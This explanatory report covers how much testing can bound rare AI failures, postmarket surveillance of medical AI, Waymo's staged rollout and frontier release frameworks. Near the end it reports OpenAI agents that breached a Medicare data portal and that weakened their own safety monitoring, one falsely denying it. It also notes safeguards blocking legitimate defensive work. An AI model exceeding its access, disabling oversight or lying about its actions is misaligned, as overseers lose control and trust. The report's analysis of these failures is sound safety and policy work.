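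If a hospital stops requiring the clinician's approval, the old trial no longer describes the workflow, however good the new model is. Even in the same workflow, a more capable model may not help if it is slower. Penda prioritized speed when it chose GPT-4o because advice is of little use once the clinician has told the patient what to do.

A null result from an uplift trial is much less likely to carry over to newer models, because a more capable model may help novices at the steps where older ones did not. A developer that cites the 2025 biology trial in support of a late-2026 model would therefore need new evidence about those steps.

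## How much testing would rule out a rare serious failure?

A study of several thousand patients can measure a tool's average effect and still miss a failure that kills one patient in 10,000. If testers see no serious failures, they can calculate how common such failures could still be.

In this calculation, a trial means a single test of the model, such as one conversation. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a serious failure, and the trials are independent of each other and representative of real use. The probability that all n trials go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

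(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
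| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians treating about 4,700 patients had the tool, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to it. This result rules out only rates of such harm above roughly 1 in 1,600 patients.

If one of 30,000 trials fails, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 6,300. The testers would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to get the limit back to 1 in 10,000. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the count strictly speaking restarts from zero, because the fixed model is a new one.

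Most safety tests are far too small to rule out rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass a 520-prompt test without a failure 95% of the time. Kaur still defends such tests for common failures, since a few hundred trials without a failure are good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100.

The number of trials needed also depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 trials and an acceptable one half as often, the regulator needs 915 trials without a failure. If an unsafe model fails once in 10,000 trials and an acceptable one still half as often, the regulator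 needs 92,097.

A reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without knowing how many trials the testers ran and how they chose them. Repeated attempts at the same task, for example, are not independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each.

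### Driving and flight software

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If there were a single death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars have since covered a distance of that order, but mostly while already in public service.

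Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is harder still. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. A company could therefore test for injuries before release, but it would have to assume that a low injury rate predicts a low death rate.

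Aviation sets even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider flight software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion 10-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

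Littlewood and Strigini also show that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If testers start with no other information, software that has run for a given period without failure has a 50% chance of running for as long again before it fails. By that reasoning, a model that has completed 30,000 trials without failure has a 50% chance of failing within its next 30,000 uses, which take 43 minutes at a million uses a day.

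The limit on what testing can show is not fixed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests affordable, which shifts the doubt to the test set-up and the scoring. With language models, too, a developer can generate 30,000 replies cheaply, but a doctor who spends two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours to read them. An automated grader is faster, but if it misses half of the dangerous replies, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 6/n.

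### Why general models make the sum harder

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but testers often write many prompts from one template, much like the 16 versions of each case in the ChatGPT Health study. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 30,000 trials without a failure provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent ones. Under Kaur's way of counting, 100 attacks by an expert who adapts each one to the model's last reply are a single trial.

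Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it replied 10,000 times to each. Larger models may do better, but a test with one reply per question could not show whether they do. Ordinary rewording of a request also changed the probability of a harmful answer, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

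Real users may ask about things the test never covered. If a model fails only when a patient takes two particular drugs together, a million clean trials without that combination put no upper bound on the risk to those patients. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known safety tests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' messages. Kaur used ordinary messages for that comparison, so the tests may be closer to what attackers write.

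Attackers choose their prompts deliberately. If one wording in 10 million defeats a model's safeguards, ordinary users may never type it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and publish it. The failure rate then depends on how many people copy the attack, which earlier random testing cannot predict.

Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so many copies can fail at once. For example, a drug recall might lead thousands of people to ask the same new question. If the model got it wrong, a month of testing before the recall would probably not have revealed the error.

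Each update weakens the evidence from earlier trials. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. Rerunning the old tests can reveal regressions, but not new failures on questions the tests do not contain.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Testers can concentrate on the most dangerous cases. Suppose chest pain comes up in 1% of conversations, and serious failures can happen only there. About 300 trials on chest pain with no serious failure would bound the failure rate at 1% in those conversations and at 1 in 10,000 over all conversations. This takes 99% fewer trials than sampling from all conversations, but the overall bound holds only if the other conversations are safe. They may not be, because a routine question about a blood test can also conceal a serious illness, as the example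 of low haemoglobin showed.

A mathematical proof can remove that assumption for part of a system. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that bounding a failure rate at one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the cases, about three million runs are enough. Such a proof is realistic for fixed dosing rules like UpDoc's, but not for open-ended medical advice.

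**Importance sampling** makes rare outputs more common during a test, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version and collect its harmful replies. They weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in five, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give the same reply, the original's estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it works only if the unsafe version can produce every kind of harmful reply that the original can.

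Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst results in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability, p, that each test query produces a harmful output, then fits a trend to the 10 highest probabilities. The paper reports that −ln p for the worst query tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

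For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful output once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 100,000 will produce a harmful output about 2% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of 10 of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to certify a low failure rate, since the true number could be 100 failures a day when the forecast is 10. In a wider set of misuse forecasts, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real queries would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt.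 They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that also works on frontier models whose internals testers cannot see. The method searches for cases where a model uses extreme amounts of computing resources and estimates how often they would occur. That estimate still depends on which prompts the testers treat as typical.

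A skilled attack campaign can also replace thousands of random prompts. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign does not succeed, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure in a test for failures that occur once in 1,000 trials. To establish the 90% figure, testers have to try their methods on models known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how well their attacks work on them.

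Testers can also use prior evidence, such as the record of an earlier version. If they count 20,000 clean trials of the old version at half weight, they need 20,000 new ones instead of 30,000. But the half weight is a judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also calculate that if testers know only that a development method has succeeded 10 times out of 10, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

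### Two safeguards that may fail together

Suppose a model advises patients on drug doses and a filter checks each answer. The model gives a dangerous answer in 1 case in 1,000, and the filter is unable to recognise a dangerous answer in 1 case in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous answer reaches a patient in 0.001 × 0.001, or one case in a million. At a million uses a day, that is one dangerous answer a day. Independence also greatly reduces the testing needed. Showing that each safeguard fails in at most 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, while showing directly that the combined rate is at most one in a million takes three million.

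Now suppose the model and the filter fail only within the same 1% of cases, such as messages in an unfamiliar dialect, and each fails in 10% of them. Each still has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but both fail together in 10% × 10%, or 1%, of these difficult cases. A dangerous answer therefore gets through in 1% × 1% of all cases, or once in 10,000. That is 100 dangerous answers a day instead of one, although separate tests of the model and the filter would give the same results as before.

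If both have failure rate p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the dialect example, ρ is only about 0.1. If ρ were 1, the filter would stop nothing, and 1,000 dangerous answers a day would reach patients. A filter built on the same model could have a ρ close to 1.

Correlated failure is a familiar problem in conventional software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Testing can easily miss the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, 100 years of testing would probably reveal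 no joint failure, even though joint failures were about 1,000 times as common as they would be if failures were independent.

It is more practical to test the filter on the model's own dangerous answers. If it catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate on such answers is probably below 1%. If the model gives a dangerous answer in 1 case in 1,000, the combined failure rate would then be below 1 in 100,000, without assuming that the model and filter fail independently. Collecting 300 dangerous answers from ordinary use would take about 300,000 conversations. Attackers could produce them faster, but those answers might be easier or harder for the filter to catch than the ones patients would receive.

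Developers can also reduce the correlation by choosing a safeguard that works differently from the model. A fixed maximum dose in the pharmacy's software would block a tenfold overdose whatever dialect the patient used, though it would not stop a normal dose of the wrong drug.

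## What can be learned only after release?

Testing before release can miss failures that are too rare to appear in a practical number of trials, and failures that depend on how people use a product routinely. Postmarket surveillance can find both, but only after the product has exposed someone to them. How much harm surveillance prevents depends on how quickly someone notices a failure and whether they can do anything about it.

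### The parts of postmarket surveillance

Regulators of medical devices have five main sources of evidence after a product is on sale:

- In an adverse-event report, a manufacturer, importer or hospital tells the FDA about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again.
- In a recall, the maker corrects a faulty device or takes it off the market. For software, the correction is often an update.
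- A registry follows everyone who receives a certain device or treatment, so researchers can count the patients who did well along with those who came to harm.
- A required follow-up study collects evidence that the regulator wanted but did not insist on before sale. The FDA can make one a condition of approval, or order one for some devices already in use.
- In routine sampling, reviewers check a share of a product's outputs, whether or not anyone has complained. Utah's plan to have doctors review 5–10% of prescription renewals is an example.

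Adverse-event reports usually start with somebody who suspects the device, but a patient harmed by a chatbot's bad advice may blame the illness instead. Registries, follow-up studies and sampling can reveal problems that nobody suspected, though they cost more.

### Recalls and clinical evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, in 182 recall events. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

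Of the recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. This share may be inflated, because the FDA had cleared many of the AI devices too recently for a late recall to have happened. But an analysis that allows for this also found that recalls came early. Its results imply that makers recalled about 3.4% of devices in the first year after clearance, 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

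Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared recalls among 903 devices with and without a clinical performance study:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but much of that gap may have other causes. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's risk of recall in its first year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates are very uncertain.

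The adjustment may also have removed part of a real effect. Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether users or makers had reported safety problems with each device. If poor testing misses a problem that later leads to a recall, this adjustment hides some of the harm done by poor testing. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for reported problems or hardware, and found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation as for those with it (interval 1.6 to 4.7).

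Neither study shows that a trial would have prevented the recalls. Recalls also depend on how many people use a device and how hard its maker looks for faults. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in their study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may have pushed these companies to launch too early, but higher sales could also have produced more complaints.

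Ren and colleagues also found that makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the other 872. Tests on stored data can hardly reveal such problems. The number of devices is small, but it makes sense that people use a product in ways its maker did not expect.

### Why reports cannot give a failure rate

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices, a lower share than for other devices cleared through 510(k). The lower share may not mean that AI devices are safer, because there are good reasons to doubt that people report most failures.

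In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the 943 reports that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023 about a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 73% did not specify whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports recorded a death, but neither contained any sign that the device was responsible.

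A large number of reports does not necessarily mean that a device is dangerous. As Babic and colleagues point out, its maker may simply be more diligent about reporting. To calculate a failure rate, a regulator would need two more numbers:

failure rate = reports ÷ (number of uses × share of failures reported)

A tool with fewer failure reports can still fail more often if people use it less or report a smaller share of its failures. Suppose tool A has 100 failure reports from a million uses, and people report 10% of its failures, so it fails once in 1,000 uses. Tool B has 20 reports from 100,000 uses, and people report 2% of its failures, so it fails once in 100 uses, ten times as often as A.

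The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had by then received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury, and it has received at least 100 since. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. If surgeons have used TruDi in about 12 times as many operations since the change as before it, the rate of reports per operation has not risen, but the published counts don't show whether they have.

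Some failures never produce an event that anyone could report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device overestimates the risk for the group, but no single result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Finding the error requires comparing many predictions with what happened to the patients.

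### The FDA's monitoring tools

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative device if there is more monitoring after sale. Innolitics and Arnold & Porter describe three tools the agency is considering.

In periodic re-testing, the maker reruns the pre-release benchmarks and checks the results against the original pass marks. This can reveal changes in the device but not in the patients, because the test cases stay the same.

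Independent clinicians could also review a sample of real conversations. If they read a random 5% and recognise every failure, about 20 failures will happen for each one they find. If a product has 10,000 conversations a month and fails in one of every 10,000, they would take 20 months, on average, to find the first failure. Reviewers would do better to read every conversation that mentions chest pain or an overdose, plus a random sample of the rest in case failures occur where nobody expected them.

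The third tool is drift detection. Drift is a change in performance over time, which can happen even if nobody alters the product. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the users change, as when a tool developed with data from younger men spreads to older men. A maker can detect this by comparing current users with the people in its tests. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. During an outbreak of a new infection, a cough and fever may call for different advice than they did a month earlier. This is harder to detect because the maker needs to know the right answers, which it may learn late or never.

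The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. They could read every conversation, but they may miss the same errors as the model they supervise. The agency was still looking for practical methods in September 2025. Crowell & Moring report that it asked the public that month how to measure AI devices' real-world performance and what should trigger a reassessment.

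### Should monitoring replace some of the evidence before sale?

Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. A study before sale covers one version of a product and one group of patients, months before launch. Companies must pay for it before earning anything, which can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring covers real users for as long as the product is on sale, and it can catch failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics's clients would benefit from this shift, but the argument has merit.

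The main objection is that the people who use the product pay for what the monitoring finds. If a product fails at rate f, people use it v times a day, and t days pass before someone notices the problem and stops it, the number of failures is about

f × v × t

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a problem that takes 30 days to stop causes about 3,000 failures if the model is used a million times a day, and 30 if it is used 10,000 times a day. Medical implants show what can go wrong when a problem takes years to stop. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that many devices later blamed for large numbers of injuries, including vaginal mesh, had reached US patients without a clinical trial.

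Companies also have less incentive to gather good evidence once a product is on sale, because they no longer need it to earn money and it may force them to stop selling. Lee and colleagues suggest authorisations that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data, which would restore some of that incentive. They also found that 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years, so a fault may not be fixed quickly even after it is found.

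Lenz notes that existing guidance allows the FDA to authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, if data collected after sale could answer them. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. Its caution would be easier to justify if the open questions were about safety. A patient who uses a harmless but ineffective device loses time and may miss out on better treatment, but an unsafe device can injure people while the data are being collected.

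Lenz notes that monitoring after sale may also need new legal authority. Current quality rules require a maker to verify a released device again when its design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. If the FDA could not compel a company to monitor its product and act on the results, it would have only the company's promise to do so in place of the evidence it gave up.

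Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward makes most sense for failures that no practical study could have found. It is hard to justify for a common and serious failure that 300 well-chosen test cases would have revealed, however good the monitoring is.

### Change control plans and supplier updates

A change control plan lists the expected changes, the tests for them, and the results each new version must achieve before the maker can release it. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, provided the device passes the tests and keeps the same intended use. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover may still need a new application.

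This arrangement suits changes that a maker can foresee, such as retraining a model on more scans. It is harder to write a plan for a model that does not exist yet. *From Bench to Bedside*, a paper on governing health care AI, describes the principles behind these plans as far from settled. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is weighing options for generative devices, ranging from a record in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before each change.

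A product's maker often does not decide when the underlying model changes. Suppose a company sells an insulin adviser that runs on another company's model. When the supplier updates the model, any of the adviser's answers may change, even though the company has not changed its own code.

The maker first has to find out that the supplier has updated the model. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help, according to Covington. A contract can require the supplier to give notice, and can let the maker stay on a fixed version for an agreed period. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced updates. If an update changes one answer in 200, a nightly test of 500 cases has about a 92% chance of including at least one changed answer. But a model's answers also vary from run to run without an update, so the maker must measure this normal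 variation before it can recognise an unusual result.

The maker then has to repeat its safety tests on the new version and check whether anything has got worse. If the new version passes, the maker can introduce it to a few users at a time. If it fails, the maker can keep the old version only until the supplier retires it, and must then find another model or withdraw the product. Patients who depend on the adviser would lose it at short notice if it were withdrawn, so a long overlap between versions is worth negotiating.

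An update can also make a fault harder for outsiders to trace. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that were not labelled as recalls. If a supplier quietly replaces a faulty model, the fault may never appear in the figures.

### Waymo as staged exposure

Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the best example of collecting evidence about an AI system in public while expanding its use in steps. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company starts with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

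A small first stage of release can reveal a very dangerous product before it hurts many people. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, a fleet would have about four injury crashes in its first million miles. A fleet three times as dangerous would have about 11, which would probably be enough to show the danger.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 95%. The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

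The human rate had to be constructed, because no one records every mile people drive and every crash they have. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper:

1. Take police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways.
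3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes.
4. Raise the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police.

The last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day. Its human drivers also include people who are drunk or half asleep, so it shows that Waymo improves on current driving, which is a lower standard than careful, sober driving.

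The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar result. Its researchers reviewed companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors, because those companies must report crashes but not mileage. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, says that reading and coding each report is unsustainable as fleets grow.

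None of this evidence covers freeways well, because Waymo's human baseline excludes them. The company had opened freeway driving in only five areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

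California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noting that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no collision or injury. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in California once that year. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

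The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than people on city streets and still handle a closed freeway lane badly. Similarly, a medical model can be good at explaining blood tests but bad at judging chest pain. The regulator acted on near misses, without waiting for enough crashes to calculate a rate. It restricted only the kind of driving that had caused concern, so the city service kept running.

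Before releasing its cars, Waymo decides whether they are ready using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by test results. The crash statistics collected after release then serve as a check on that decision.

### What OpenAI's incident reports reveal

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have no measure comparable to a count of miles. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

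In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For comparison, a US medical device maker normally has 30 days to report a serious malfunction, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Some laws now also require frontier developers to report certain incidents.

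The delay matters even if the breach did little damage. Until a government knows that someone has entered its system, it cannot check what they reached, warn the people affected or look for the same weakness elsewhere. The developer may be the only one able to tell that the intruder was its own agent.

Four days after the count of 19, OpenAI described two more recent cases. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases expose a weakness in any plan to rely on monitoring after release, because an agent with enough access, unlike a medical device, can interfere with the system that records its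 failures.

The disclosures describe failures in enough detail for other developers to test for them, but they cannot show how often agents misbehave. Even if OpenAI had found every case, 19 would be alarming in 10,000 tasks but might be a good record in a billion. The list includes only cases that someone noticed and OpenAI chose to publish. The cases cluster in May and June, perhaps because the agents improved afterwards or because OpenAI needed several months to find and investigate later cases. To settle these questions, OpenAI would have to publish the number of tasks, how it searched for misbehaviour, and when each incident happened, when OpenAI learned of it and when the people affected did.

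### When learning after release is acceptable

It is reasonable to leave a question about safety open at release if five conditions hold.

Developers can learn from harm after release only if people can detect it. Unlike a car crash, which is obvious within seconds, a missed cancer may stay hidden for years, and by then nobody may remember what the chatbot said. If harm is slow to appear or easy to blame on something else, the developer needs to follow users over time, because complaints will not be enough.

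**The harm is limited.** Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so a single flaw could cause thousands of failures. Limits on the number of users, or on what an agent can reach, prevent this.

If a question is left until after release, any resulting harm should be reversible, or evidence from before release should show that it is rare enough to accept. A clinic can correct a confusing explanation of a blood test at the next visit, but it cannot undo a fatal insulin dose. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded.

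Use of a model grows in steps after release, and the size of each step matters. By the rule of three, if a model has been used n times without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. That record is compatible with as many as about 30 serious failures in the next stage if it has ten times as many uses, or about six if it has twice as many, whether n is 1,000 or a million. This assumes that someone would have noticed a failure in the earlier stage and that the new users resemble the old ones. Waymo's move from city streets to freeways changed the kind of driving, so miles on city streets were poor evidence about how its cars would perform on freeways.

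**Someone can stop the model.** That person needs the authority to act on early warnings, a technical way to switch off the dangerous function, and a workable alternative for users. A hospital will find it very hard to switch off a model if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

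## What evidence now decides whether a frontier model is released?

In the United States and the European Union, a developer does not need a regulator's approval to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models at a given time. The developer decides whether to release it, usually under a safety framework that it wrote itself. The company that judges the evidence is therefore the same one that paid to build the model and will earn money from it.

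### From threshold to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how such a policy works:

1. OpenAI defines two dangerous levels of capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. It tests each new model to judge which levels the model has reached.
3. If a model reaches one of these levels, OpenAI adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and limiting who can use it.
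4. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on a report about the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they are sufficient.

In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole process without human help. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

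OpenAI can release a model that it rates Critical. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. Before the release, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out a Critical rating. US medical device law treats uncertainty similarly, placing a device with no predecessor in Class III by default. But the FDA must be satisfied with the evidence before a Class III device can be sold, whereas OpenAI needed only its own leaders' approval to release Astra.

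### What a model can do and what it is for

Suppose a hospital uses GPT-6 Astra to explain blood tests and a bank uses it to write code. Both are using a model rated Critical for cybersecurity, although neither wants to attack anyone. A device regulator would start from the hospital's purpose and probably put the function in a low tier. Capability tiers don't depend on the intended purpose because an attacker will ignore it, and a label or disclaimer doesn't change what the attacker can do with the model.

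Good performance moves a model into a higher capability tier, whereas it helps a medical device reach the market. A model that was very bad at both hacking and medicine would cross none of OpenAI's thresholds, so under OpenAI's framework there would be no reason to keep it out of a health chatbot.

OpenAI does consider a user's purpose when it decides which safeguards apply to them. Vetted security specialists can use a configuration called Daybreak Blue, which has fewer restrictions on defensive work. OpenAI found that, when asked to demonstrate that a software flaw is real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The standard safeguards therefore also block people who are trying to fix flaws.

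### Benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, benchmarks supply much of the evidence about capability. OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work to judge whether the model had reached High in biology:

| Subject of the questions | Number | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
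|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Most of these thresholds roughly equal the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The tacit knowledge threshold is the score that experts' most common answers would get.

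The last column is an upper limit because GPT-6 Astra is trained to avoid some biology questions, which lowers its score without making it less knowledgeable. On the tacit-knowledge test, it answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and avoided 16, so its real ability lies between 63% and 90%, a range that includes the threshold. OpenAI used the upper limit, concluded that the model had exceeded three of the four thresholds, and treated it as High as a precaution. This is sensible when a low score could give false reassurance.

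In the tests for the Critical level in biology, the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. It fell short of all four thresholds, including in tests of a version without trained refusals. But OpenAI calls its approach to setting the three new thresholds preliminary, and the approach relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The decision not to treat the model as Critical is only as reliable as those thresholds, and nobody has shown that a model below them cannot help an expert.

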